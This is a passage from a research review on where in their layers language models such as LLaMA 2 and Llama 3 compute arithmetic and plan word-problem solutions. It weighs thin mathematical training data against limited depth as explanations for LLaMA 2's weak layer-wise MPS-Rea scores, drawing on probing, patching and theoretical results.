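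The two studies still partly conflict. They used different models and expressions, and Mamidanna and colleagues never tested brackets or mixed multiplication with addition. Mamidanna and colleagues also averaged only within one fixed form, so the averages always preserved information about the order of operations. These results leave open whether a model has to start combining particular numbers earlier when the order varies. The operator study's text lists the attention steps in layers 5, 11 and 19 as the ones the intermediate results depend on most, but a figure caption lists layers 9, 13 and 19. Running both interventions on the same model and expressions would be a fairer comparison.

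### From short sums to word problems

The stripped-down Llama-3-8B does well on plain questions such as "What is the sum of 42 and 20?" but fails on even the simplest stories. When it has to complete "Together they have" after reading that John has 42 cookies and Jane has 20, it keeps only 0.5% of the intact model's correct answers. It keeps 2% for a similar subtraction story and does just as badly on short Python programs.

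The stripped-down model could fail on a story about cookies even if the early layers don't add up the numbers. Information about a number may have to move to a nearby word, such as "cookies", before the last token can use it, or the last token may collect the numbers in layers other than 15 and 16. Still, the result means that the 15-layer figure holds only for plain sums.

The calculation seems to happen at the same depth however the problem is written. Naganna and colleagues' probe passed 50% at layer 19 of Llama-3-8B whether the problem was a bare sum, a line of code or a one-step word problem. They also identified neurons that matter in all three formats. When the model solved a word problem but failed on the matching bare sum, they copied the activity of these neurons from the first run into the second. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. But the copied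 activity might have carried the finished answer, so the experiment is better evidence for a shared output than for a shared calculation.

Models can also compute sums to answer questions that don't mention addition. To find the month three months after November, a Llama model appears to compute 3 + 11 = 14 before converting the result to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) detected this intermediate sum by patching hidden states from such questions into ordinary additions, which worked more than 60% of the time. Some of the patches from additions into calendar questions worked best at layer 18.

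*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for problems with several steps. Qu and Gomes tested Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, on GSM8K problems with varied names and numbers. They prompted the model to answer without written steps and probed the position just before the final answer. Names and objects from the story became unreadable there at layer 22. The numbers from the problem became readable at layer 40, with 77% accuracy. Accuracy for the final answer was at chance level at layer 40 and reached 93% at the last layer.

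They checked the arrival of the numbers by patching between two problems that tell the same story with different numbers. In one run, they replaced the hidden states of the entire question with those from the other run, then let the model write its solution. The effect was

$$\rho = \frac{\ell^* - \ell_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{source}} - \ell_{\text{target}}},$$

where each $\ell$ is the log-probability of the patched problem's original answer: after the patch, in the normal run of that problem, and in the normal run of the other problem. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it had the same effect as swapping the question. The effect was 0.62 at layer 39 and only 0.26 at layer 40, so by then the model had mostly finished taking the numbers from the question.

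Qu and Gomes also tried to find where the model determines which operations a problem needs, which is closer to reasoning in the usual sense than calculation is. They paired each problem with a longer version that needs one more step, and gave the model a written solution that was complete only for the shorter version. On the longer problem, the model should go on to the missing step. They replaced the hidden state at the end of the solution with the one from the shorter problem. At layer 30 this had almost no effect (0.08), but at layer 36 it made the model nearly as ready to state its final answer as it was on the shorter problem (0.88). The plan therefore seems to take effect at this position about 40% to 45% of the way up the layers.

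To test this further, they switched off 297 attention heads in layers 23 to 36. Accuracy on problems the model normally solves fell to 2%, compared with 98% when they switched off the same number of random heads in other layers. In 91% of the failures they examined, the model had understood the problem but applied wrong operations or left some out. Because the random heads were all in other layers, the comparison shows that this part of the model matters for planning, but not that these heads matter more than others in the same layers.

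LLaMA 2 70B also has 80 layers. If it works in a similar way, it selects operations far above its first layer and does the calculation higher still. But LLaMA 2 splits numbers into digits, so some layer has to join the 4 and the 2 of 42 before the model can use the number in a sum. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their results might not hold for such models, and Mamidanna and colleagues say their method would first need to be extended. One option would be to average over problems that share all the digits of a number, which would keep the 42 intact and erase only the other numbers.

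## Whether thin coverage of mathematics in training explains the result

The last layer of LLaMA 2 7B scored only 2.2 points higher on MPS-Rea than the first. The gap should be far larger if models plan and calculate in layers far above the lowest. One of the two reasons Chen and colleagues suggest is that LLaMA 2 saw too little mathematical text in training, so its upper layers never learned enough mathematics to score much higher.

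Meta has not disclosed LLaMA 2's training text, as Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) note in *Llemma*, so nobody outside Meta can check the premise directly. Some of Chen and colleagues' scores peak a few layers below the top. They also blame this on a lack of training text, but concede that they have no straightforward way to prove it.

### What the conjecture predicts

Let $A_l(m)$ be the MPS-Rea accuracy at layer $l$ of a model whose training included an amount $m$ of mathematical text. The gap between the last layer $L$ and the first is

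$$G(m) = A_L(m) - A_1(m).$$

According to the conjecture, $G$ is small because $m$ is small, so training the same model on more mathematics should widen the gap. Nearly all of the change should come from the last layer's score. The first layer's score should stay near 45%, because a single layer can do little with a word problem, however much mathematics the model is trained on. If both scores rose by the same amount, the gap would not widen, and the conjecture would be wrong.

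A constant first-layer score would not show that the first layer reasons, because a score based on surface cues would stay constant too. The last layer is more informative. If more training made the model much better at writing solutions while its last-layer score stayed near 47%, the test would be missing the improvement, and a lack of mathematical text could not explain the small gap.

### A test with existing models

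Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, although the necessary models exist. Meta trained LLaMA 2 7B on code to make Code Llama 7B, which Azerbayev and colleagues then trained on mathematics to make Llemma 7B. Researchers could test every layer of all three on MPS-Rea. Code Llama would be the control, because 500 billion extra tokens of code did not improve its GSM8K score. If the gap widened as much in Code Llama as in Llemma, the cause would be additional training in general, not mathematics.

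The closest published work is by Nepal and colleagues, who found the same critical layers in base models and in versions with further training. But they removed layers instead of scoring them, and they varied post-training, not the amount of mathematics in pre-training.

Few studies have also probed models at different training checkpoints. *Convergent Evolution* tracks how well a probe can read properties such as a number's last digit from the embeddings of a small model as it trains on ordinary text. The probe's accuracy rose smoothly from the start, but the experiment did not test the layers above the embeddings.

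### LLaMA 2's own scores

Chen and colleagues' results contain some evidence that thin coverage alone does not explain the result. The three LLaMA 2 models learned from the same data, but the last layer leads the first by 2.2 points in the 7B model, 1.7 in the 13B model and 7.2 in the 70B model.

The difference disappears if we compare the first layer with the best layer instead of the last. The best layer then leads by 7.3, 7.1 and 7.2 points. We would expect equal gaps if the training data were the limiting factor. We would also expect them if the test were, for example because LLaMA 2 wrote the wrong options and so assigns them high probability at any size.

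LLaMA 2's training certainly covered some kinds of mathematics well enough. In the arithmetic test, the last layer of the 7B model picks the right sum 99.5% of the time for whole numbers with one or two digits, and 89% of the time for five or six digits. The lower layers have almost no such ability, so the training text contained enough arithmetic to produce a wide gap between the lower layers and the last. If coverage was too thin, it must have been in something more specific, such as worked solutions to word problems.

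### Frequent numbers and correct answers

Coverage does seem to affect arithmetic, even from one number to the next. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J and two smaller models that learned from the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of text. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, then asked the models questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" The first number was below 100 and the second ran from 1 to 50, which gave 5,000 questions for each operation. They sorted the questions by the frequency of the first number and calculated

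$$\Delta = \text{accuracy}_{\text{most frequent }10\%} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{least frequent }10\%}.$$

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and $\Delta$ was 77.6 points. For addition, accuracy was 88.2% and $\Delta$ was 16.8 points.

These are large differences, but each tenth contains only about ten numbers. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues say they make no causal claim. Even the less frequent numbers occur on the order of millions of times in the Pile, so a model can multiply a number badly even when it is very common in the training data.

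Frequency mattered less when the rule was simpler. To convert decades to years, GPT-J only had to append a zero. With eight examples in the prompt, it got 99.6% of these questions right, and $\Delta$ fell to zero.

The study measured only final answers. Frequent numbers might have better representations in the lowest layers, or the higher layers might calculate better with them.

### Adding mathematical text

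Continued training provides causal evidence because it changes the training text while keeping the model's size fixed. Azerbayev and colleagues trained Code Llama 7B on another 200 billion tokens, 95% of them from Proof-Pile-2, their collection of scientific papers, mathematical web pages and mathematical code. Two later projects similarly trained Llama 3 models further. *MathCoder2* (2024) added mathematical text along with code expressing the same reasoning, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports results for 73 billion tokens of mathematical web text. The table shows the accuracy of written solutions before and after continued training.

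| Starting model | Added text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 200 billion tokens (Llemma) | 10.5% → 36.4% | 4.5% → 18.0% |
| Code Llama 34B | 50 billion tokens (Llemma) | 29.6% → 51.5% | 12.2% → 25.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Mathematics and code (MathCoder2) | 54.8% → 69.9% | 21.4% → 38.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73 billion tokens of web text | 28.2% → 49.5% | 6.9% → 23.4% |

LLaMA 2 7B, the base model for Code Llama 7B, scored 11.8% on GSM8K and 3.2% on MATH. Llemma 7B outscored Code Llama 34B, which is almost five times its size, on both tests. So the 7B architecture could learn much more mathematics than LLaMA 2's training taught it, as the conjecture requires.

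Mathematical training can improve a model's written solutions without raising its multiple-choice score by much. After training on only 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, the Llama 3.2 model gained 10.2 points on GSM8K and 7.5 on MATH, which both test written solutions. The average gain over three tests was 6.3 points, which implies a gain of only about 1 point on the third, the multiple-choice MathQA. If mathematical training affects MPS-Rea scores as it does MathQA scores, the last-layer score on MPS-Rea could stay low even in a model with plenty of such training.

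The kind of text matters as well as the amount. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025), adding written-out reasoning to the training text raised GSM8K accuracy from 19.2% to 50.1%, with no other difference in training. In *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), 8B models trained on different mathematical collections scored 40.6% on MATH with the best collection and 35.8% and 34.0% with two others, all after 100 billion tokens. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) reports that training examples helped more when they shared a solution approach with the test problems, by an average of 10.8 points over five models. LLaMA 2 might therefore have seen a lot of mathematics but few texts that reason through problems like those in GSM8K.

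More mathematics in training does not remove every weakness. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) describes a 7B model specialised in mathematics that solves over 80% of MATH problems but less than 60% of questions that chain two grade-school problems. Some reported gains may also be inflated, because test problems can end up in the training text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives early versions of Qwen as an example.

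The benefit of specialised pre-training also shrinks in large models. *AceMath* (2024) gave ordinary and mathematics-trained versions of the same models identical further training. At 72 billion parameters, the two versions scored almost the same, perhaps because the ordinary version had already seen enough mathematics.

### Shortcuts when examples are scarce

A controlled experiment shows what a model does when it sees too few examples of a task. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 163 million parameters to make comparisons, such as which of two countries is larger. The training data totaled 1.1 billion tokens and mixed ordinary text with sentences that state the correct answer to such comparisons. The researchers varied the share of these sentences.

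At regular points in training, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to predict the language model's choices from how often each country had appeared in the training text, which country came first in the question, and each country's actual size. They then left out each factor in turn to see how much worse the predictions became.

| Share of comparison sentences | What the model learned |
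|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | To favour the more frequent country, then to choose by position |
| 0.1% | The same two shortcuts, then the correct comparison from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | To favour the more frequent country, then the correct comparison within 1,000 steps |

A model trained on too few examples kept using a shortcut for the rest of training. Even the models that learned the task remained more accurate when the correct country was the more frequent one. OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained only on natural text, went through the same phases in the same order. However, not every phase appeared for every task and model size.

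This suggests a version of the coverage conjecture that fits LLaMA 2 better than the original. Surface cues could produce the first layer's score, and training could have included too few worked problems for the upper layers to replace those cues with reasoning. But Chan and colleagues measured only the models' choices, not what individual layers contribute. Their added sentences also had exactly the same form as the test questions, whereas word problems vary much more, so the 0.1% threshold is weak evidence of how much text LLaMA 2 would have needed.

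### A correct answer within 256 attempts

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, argue that LLaMA 2 7B had learned enough mathematics. They trained it further on 7,500 worked examples and had it write 256 solutions to each test problem. At least one solution reached the right answer for 97.7% of GSM8K problems and 72.0% of MATH problems. On average, 48.2% of the solutions reached the right answer on GSM8K and 7.9% on MATH.

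The higher figures are weaker evidence than they seem. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^{256},$$

which is 92% even when $p$ is only 1%. GSM8K answers are often small whole numbers, and only the final answer counts, so a faulty solution can be right by luck.

An average of 48.2% is too high to be luck. Without the further training, LLaMA 2 7B gets about 12% when its prompt includes eight solved examples. The further training used 7,500 examples, a tiny addition to the 2 trillion tokens of text the model had already learned from. They could hardly have taught it grade-school mathematics from nothing, so it must have had much of the ability already and used it unreliably.

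The 7B model became more reliable with still more examples, reaching 82.6% on GSM8K after training on 960,000 problems and solutions written by GPT-4 Turbo. Li and colleagues estimate $q$, the probability that a single step is right, by assuming that a solution with $s$ steps is right with probability $q^s$. Their estimate rose from 78.9% with 7,500 examples to 94.2% with 960,000. For a four-step problem, this would raise accuracy from 39% to 79%.

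These results are evidence against the claim that the 7B model lacks the ability to solve such problems even at its top layer, at least when it can write out its steps. They are compatible with thin coverage in the narrow sense that LLaMA 2 had seen too few worked word problems to solve them consistently.

Unreliability could also keep the MPS-Rea score low. A model that is wrong on half its attempts assigns a lot of probability to wrong solutions like those in the test, so a model with considerable ability could still score 47% at the last layer.

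### Training changes the embeddings too

The prediction that first-layer scores stay the same assumes that more mathematics mainly improves the upper layers, but training also shapes the embeddings. *Convergent Evolution* compares 300-million-parameter models trained only on addition, some with numbers of up to nine digits and others with numbers of up to three. A probe trained to place each number's embedding on a circle according to its last digit was right 84% of the time for a model trained on nine-digit addition and 11% of the time for one trained on three-digit addition. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

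The amount of training does not explain the difference, since both groups trained on 3 billion tokens. The paper attributes it to the way the tokenizer splits numbers. Each token covers up to three digits, so a longer number takes several tokens. To add 1,742 and 3,581, the model has to add the final tokens, 742 and 581, to get 1,323, then write 323 and carry the 1. It must therefore learn that sums start again from 0 after 999, and circles are a natural way to represent this. In three-digit addition, every number and every sum is a single token, and no sum exceeds 999, so the model does not have to learn this pattern.

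A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. The embeddings developed the pattern when the tokenizer split numbers into blocks of three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens.

In ordinary text, the context of numbers matters more than their frequency. After training on about 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, a linear probe could read the last digit from a model's embeddings about 87% of the time. When the researchers trained on the same pages with every number replaced by a random one, but kept each number's overall frequency, accuracy fell to chance. The frequencies that Razeghi and colleagues counted are therefore not enough to produce this structure. The model trained on the original text also learned addition faster afterwards, so coverage that shapes the embeddings may also help the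 layers above.

None of this explains LLaMA 2's scores. LLaMA 2 splits numbers into single digits, so its embeddings identify the last digit without a circle. But a comparison between LLaMA 2 and Llemma should include a readout of the embeddings, in case additional training on mathematics has changed the first layer's input.

### The flat scores in the lowest layers

Thin coverage could help explain why the last layer scores only 47%. But a layer that has learned too little mathematics should score close to guessing, so thin coverage cannot explain the first layer's 44.8%, its very low MPS-Cal score, or the flat MPS-Rea scores in the layers just above it. Surface cues remain the better explanation for these results.

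Researchers could test whether surface cues and thin coverage together explain the result by giving LLaMA 2 7B and Llemma 7B several versions of each MPS-Rea question, each with a different correct option. If this explanation is right, the first layer's accuracy should fall to the guessing rate in both models, and the last layer should do clearly better in Llemma.

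## Whether too few steps of computation explain the result

Chen and colleagues' other suggested reason for the small gap is that LLaMA 2 7B has too little capacity for mathematics, even at its top layer. A single layer, the first few layers together or the whole model could lack capacity, and the expected scores differ between these cases.

If a single layer can't do enough computation to solve the problems, the first layer should score close to guessing on MPS-Rea, or roughly 20%. It scores 44.8%, so assuming a weak first layer makes the result harder to explain, unless the score comes from surface cues. If the first few layers together can't do enough, the scores should stay flat at first and then rise, and they do stay flat up to layer 14. If the whole model can't do enough, which is what Chen and colleagues had in mind, even the last layer should score low.

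A model's capacity depends on the width of its layers, which determines how much it can do at once, and on the number of layers, which limits how many computations can build on one another.

### Adding eight numbers in rounds

Suppose a machine can do many additions at once, but each addition can combine only two numbers. To add 3, 8, 5, 1, 9, 2, 7 and 4, it first adds them in pairs, which gives 11, 6, 11 and 11. The second round gives 17 and 22, and the third gives 39. In general, $n$ numbers take $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds. More adders would not help, because each round needs the results of the one before.

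However, an attention step can combine more than two numbers at once. If it gives each of the eight numbers the same weight, its output is their average, 4.875, and multiplying this by 8 gives 39. A single layer could therefore estimate the sum of a long list. Getting every digit right is harder because of the carries.

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing out any steps. Some of the models ran the same layer several times in a row.

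| Model | 8 numbers | 32 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 2 layers | 85.8% | 38.8% |
| 3 layers | 97.2% | 60.7% |
| 12 layers | 100% | 100% |
| 1 layer, run 12 times | 99.9% | 99.6% |

Running a layer 12 times adds steps but no parameters, so the one-layer model failed because it had too few steps. Two layers were enough for most sums of eight numbers, even though adding the numbers in pairs takes three rounds. So the number of rounds is only a rough guide to how many layers a model needs.

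In another task, the model had to follow a trail through a sequence of letters. In "b a c a", the last letter is "a", and "c" comes after the previous "a", so one hop leads to "c". The next hop starts from there. A one-layer model got 48.9% right with 16 hops and 49.0% with 32, while guessing would get at least 25%. When the researchers ran the single layer six times, it got 99.9% and 99.5%, respectively. If one pass through the layer had followed part of the trail, it should have done worse on the longer one. The nearly equal scores suggest that it relied on some regularity in the sequences that has little to do with hopping. The first layer of LLaMA 2 could similarly beat guessing on MPS-Rea without following the steps of a solution.

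### What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

Nearly all language models are transformers, which consist of attention and feed-forward steps. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems using gates that check whether at least, or at most, a certain number of their inputs are 1. A longer input may require a wider circuit, but never a deeper one. The class includes multiplying two numbers and adding up a list of numbers of any length.

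The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the model grows only logarithmically with the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the limit to precision far higher than is practical. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may still solve short versions of a problem outside the class. The limit also does not apply if the model can read its own earlier output.

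Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied this kind of analysis to arithmetic expressions with brackets, such as 7 × (6 + 5 × (2 + 3)). They used remainders after division by a fixed prime, so that every number is a single token. Their result assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class in which circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. This assumption is widely believed but unproven. If it is true, then for any number of layers $L$ and any polynomial $Q$, there is a length $n$ at which no transformer with $L$ layers and a width of at most $Q(n)$ can evaluate every expression directly. The same holds for solving systems of linear equations.

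In a nested expression, the outer operations depend on the results of the inner ones. Parallel methods can reduce the number of rounds of computation to roughly the logarithm of the expression's length, but nobody has found a method that needs only a fixed number of rounds. A plain sum is easier because the order of the additions does not matter.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated how large a problem a given number of layers can solve. One problem is recognising regular languages, which involves tracking a state as it changes, such as the position of a ball hidden under one of five cups as the cups are swapped. Another is determining whether two points in a network are connected, which resembles following a chain of logical implications.

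| Layers | Length of the string | Points in the network |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 | 128 |
| 80 | 440,000 | 2.1 billion |

These are the depths of the smallest and largest LLaMA 2 models. By these figures, doubling the length of the string takes four more layers, and doubling the size of the network takes two. The figures describe what a transformer could do with the right weights, which training might not find. But in the team's experiments with regular languages, the depth models needed closely matched the theory.

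GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps to solve, so a theorem about very long inputs cannot explain why a 32-layer model does badly on them.

### Written steps and repeated layers

Feng and colleagues also proved that a five-layer transformer can evaluate these expressions if it writes out the intermediate steps, and that its width does not have to grow with the expression's length. Four layers are enough for systems of equations. At each step, the model carries out an operation and copies the rest of the expression, so the next pass can build on the result.

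In their experiments, three-layer models that wrote out their steps solved nearly all of the problems, which included expressions with up to six operators and systems of up to five equations. Models with three to five layers that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60%.

The solutions in MPS-Rea contain written steps too. To predict the total of 1,188 in the monkey problem, LLaMA 2 only has to add the subtotals 756 and 432, regardless of how many steps led to them. Problems with more steps therefore require little extra depth from the model. But even one addition of two three-digit numbers could be too much computation for the first layer.

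Repeating layers is another way to get more steps. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can handle strings and networks of any size if it repeats a block of layers about $\log_2 n$ times for an input of length $n$. With a chain of thought, the number of written steps has to grow faster than $\log_2 n$. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a model repeating its layers $m$ times can reproduce $m$ steps of another model's chain of thought without writing them down.

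They also tried repetition in language models trained on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. The table shows the models' average scores on sets of simple word problems and on factual questions answered from memory.

| Model | Word problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 9.7% | 1.8% |
| 4 layers, run 6 times | 24.8% | 6.7% |
| 24 layers | 29.3% | 11.2% |

Repeating layers closed 77% of the gap between the 4-layer and the 24-layer model on word problems, but 52% on factual questions. Twelve layers run twice scored 34.3% on word problems, higher than the 24-layer model. Word problems seem to depend more on the number of steps, and factual recall more on the number of parameters.

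The four-layer model's score is also a rough guide to what the lowest layers of a language model can do. Training directly improved its fourth layer's predictions, yet the model solved fewer than one in ten word problems. The fourth layer of a deeper model gets no such training, so an early readout from that layer would probably do worse.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) studies repetition in models trained from scratch to combine several facts. With more repetitions, these models could answer questions that chain together more facts than any question in their training, for example, ten facts instead of five. Too many repetitions made the answers worse, an effect the paper calls overthinking.

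### Addition in a single layer

One layer can do more than these results might suggest. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first the model only memorised these pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, so it must have learned a general method.

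The method uses circles. The embeddings store each number $a$ as $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. The attention and feed-forward steps combine the values for $a$ and $b$ into the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$. The output step then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of about

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are constants. For the right answer, every cosine in the sum is 1. At any single frequency, the closest wrong answers reach 0.998, which makes them hard to tell apart from the right one. The model therefore adds up five frequencies, because a wrong answer that comes close at one of them falls behind at others. When Nanda and colleagues removed these frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved the model's performance.

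A single layer can also add more than two numbers. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that one-layer transformers learned to compute the remainders of sums of up to five numbers. Width can therefore replace depth to some extent, but the paper also cites a proof that, for networks with one hidden layer, either the number of neurons or the number of training steps must grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

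Ordinary addition has carries, which remainders avoid. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer model to add two five-digit numbers, with a separate token for each digit. The model writes the answer from left to right, one digit per forward pass, and does a new single-layer calculation for each digit. For the thousands digit, its three attention heads work as follows:

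- One head adds the two thousands digits and ignores any carry.
- Another determines whether the hundreds column produces a carry, adds up to exactly 9, or does neither.
- The remaining head determines whether the tens column produces a carry.

The feed-forward step then has to turn each of 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations into a digit. Quirke and Barez believe it has memorised all 60, but they did not test this.

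This method works for 45 + 55 but fails for 445 + 555. In the second sum, the hundreds and tens columns both add up to 9. Whether the thousands digit should be 0 or 1 depends on the units column, which none of the heads takes into account. In random five-digit problems, a carry has to pass through at least two columns that add up to 9 with probability

$$3 \times 0.45 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1.35\%.$$

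Such a carry can start in any of the three lowest columns. Two random digits produce a carry 45% of the time and add up to 9 in 10% of cases. The result fits the model's overall accuracy of about 99%.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, largely solved the problem. They trained 46 models, most with two or three layers, and included many more examples of long carries in the training data. Of these models, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems. The accurate models treat a column that adds up to 9 as undecided until they have information about the columns to its right. But the researchers changed both the number of layers and the training examples, so the improvement does not prove that one layer is too few.

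Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that in small two-layer models the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, and the second determines which columns receive a carry and adds it. Kruthoff also reports suggestive evidence of the same method in three 7-billion-parameter language models.

Larger language models such as GPT-J and Llama-3-8B do similar calculations in much higher layers. One reason may be that the small models' task is much easier. In Nanda and colleagues' model, the two numbers are always in the same places and the operation is always addition. A language model first has to find the numbers in the text, join their digits or tokens, and identify the operation. Its lowest layers also have to process every other kind of text. Training improves only the final prediction, so computing a sum by layer 1 has no benefit if later layers can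 compute it in time.

### Depth in models trained on word problems

Word problems require planning as well as calculation. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. In one problem, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High is the sum of the two. The sentences come in random order, and some describe quantities that don't affect the answer. To keep the arithmetic easy, all results are remainders after division by 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7.

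The solutions in the training data contain every necessary step and no others. To imitate them, a model has to work out which quantities it needs before it writes the first step. A 12-layer model learned to do this almost perfectly. It also solved many problems that required more steps than any in its training data.

Ye and colleagues then compared models of different shapes. The smaller models all have about the same number of parameters, and the larger ones have about twice as many. The accuracies are averages over several sets of problems, including ones longer than those in training. The width is the number of values in each hidden state.

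| Layers | Smaller models (width) | Larger models (width) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.2% (1,344) | 68.6% (1,920) |
| 8 | 90.3% (960) | 91.3% (1,344) |
| 12 | 91.9% (768) | 92.1% (1,088) |
| 16 | 92.5% (640) | 95.0% (960) |
| 20 | 94.0% (576) | 94.7% (832) |

The 20-layer model did far better than the four-layer model, despite having half as many parameters. The difference was greatest on long problems. Among problems that end with the question, the 20-layer model solved 99.8% of those with 21 operations, the most in the harder training set, and the four-layer model solved 71.7%. On problems with 32 operations, they solved 87.4% and 27.3%. On average, going from four layers to eight improved accuracy much more than adding further layers did.

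Depth mattered in Ye and colleagues' experiments even though the models wrote out their steps. To solve these problems, a model has to start from the question and trace which quantities depend on which others, and the written solutions do not include this tracing. Ye and colleagues note that a model would need less depth if they did. Feng and colleagues' three-layer models may have succeeded because the next operation in an expression is usually easy to find, for example inside the innermost brackets.

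To see how this planning develops across layers, the team trained probes to predict whether a given quantity is necessary for the answer. They sorted the necessary quantities by their distance from the question. A quantity has distance 1 if the answer depends on it directly, distance 2 if a distance-1 quantity depends on it directly, and so on up to 8. In the 20-layer model, probes on low layers did well only at short distances. Accuracy rose with the layer and fell with distance, so the model seems to work backwards from the question as it moves up the layers.

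The low layers' success at short distances may need little reasoning. A quantity at distance 1 often appears in the same sentence as the quantity the question asks for, so a layer could find it by matching words. The distance comparison also includes only necessary quantities, so a probe that always predicted "necessary" would score 100% on it. The team's separate tests on all quantities rule out such a probe for the last layer, where accuracy was mostly above 95%, but not for the lowest layers.

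Ye and colleagues also caution that $t$ steps of planning need not take $t$ layers. One layer might do several steps at once, perhaps less accurately as the number of steps grows. We therefore cannot infer from the results how many layers LLaMA 2 needs for a particular problem.

Saunshi and colleagues ran a simpler version of the experiment, in which the problems were written as equations instead of sentences and had only seven possible answers. A one-layer model got 24.5% right, compared with 54.0% for two layers, 71.3% for four and 73.2% for eight. Running the single layer eight times also gave 73.2%.

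After a correction for guessing, Saunshi and colleagues' one-layer model, which was trained for such problems, solved about 12% of them, whereas the first layer of LLaMA 2 7B would have to solve 31% of the MPS-Rea questions to reach its score. The LLaMA 2 layer is much wider and only has to recognise a solution, which is easier than producing an answer. But the one-layer model had nothing else to learn and did not have to understand English, so it would be surprising if a layer trained on general text did so much better by reasoning.

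### LLaMA 2 as a whole

The 12-layer model that solved Ye and colleagues' problems has only about 100 million parameters. LLaMA 2 7B has 32 much wider layers, so its architecture should have enough capacity for grade-school word problems, at least when it can write out the steps. Its learned weights might still be inadequate, but that would be a failure of training, and a few thousand worked examples corrected part of it.

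The larger LLaMA 2 models also provide little evidence that too few layers explain the result. The 70B model has two and a half times as many layers as the 7B model, but its best layer scores no higher on MPS-Rea. Extra layers might not help if a model doesn't use them, and Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use more of their depth on harder problems.

Newer models can do much more without written reasoning. Redwood Research estimated from 43 benchmarks that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question that takes people about three minutes. It also estimated that the length of question models can answer at this rate, measured by how long people take, has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019.

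Researchers could test what the lowest layers of LLaMA 2 can do by cutting the 7B model off after 1, 2, 4 or 8 layers and training each shortened model on worked solutions to word problems. They could then test each one on MPS-Rea questions altered to rule out surface cues, and compare its score with that of the original model's early readout at the same layer. If both scored close to guessing, those layers would probably have too little capacity for the task. If only the shortened model did well, either the layers could do more than ordinary training had taught them, or the early readout was missing what they had learned. A trained readout on the original layers could distinguish these two cases.
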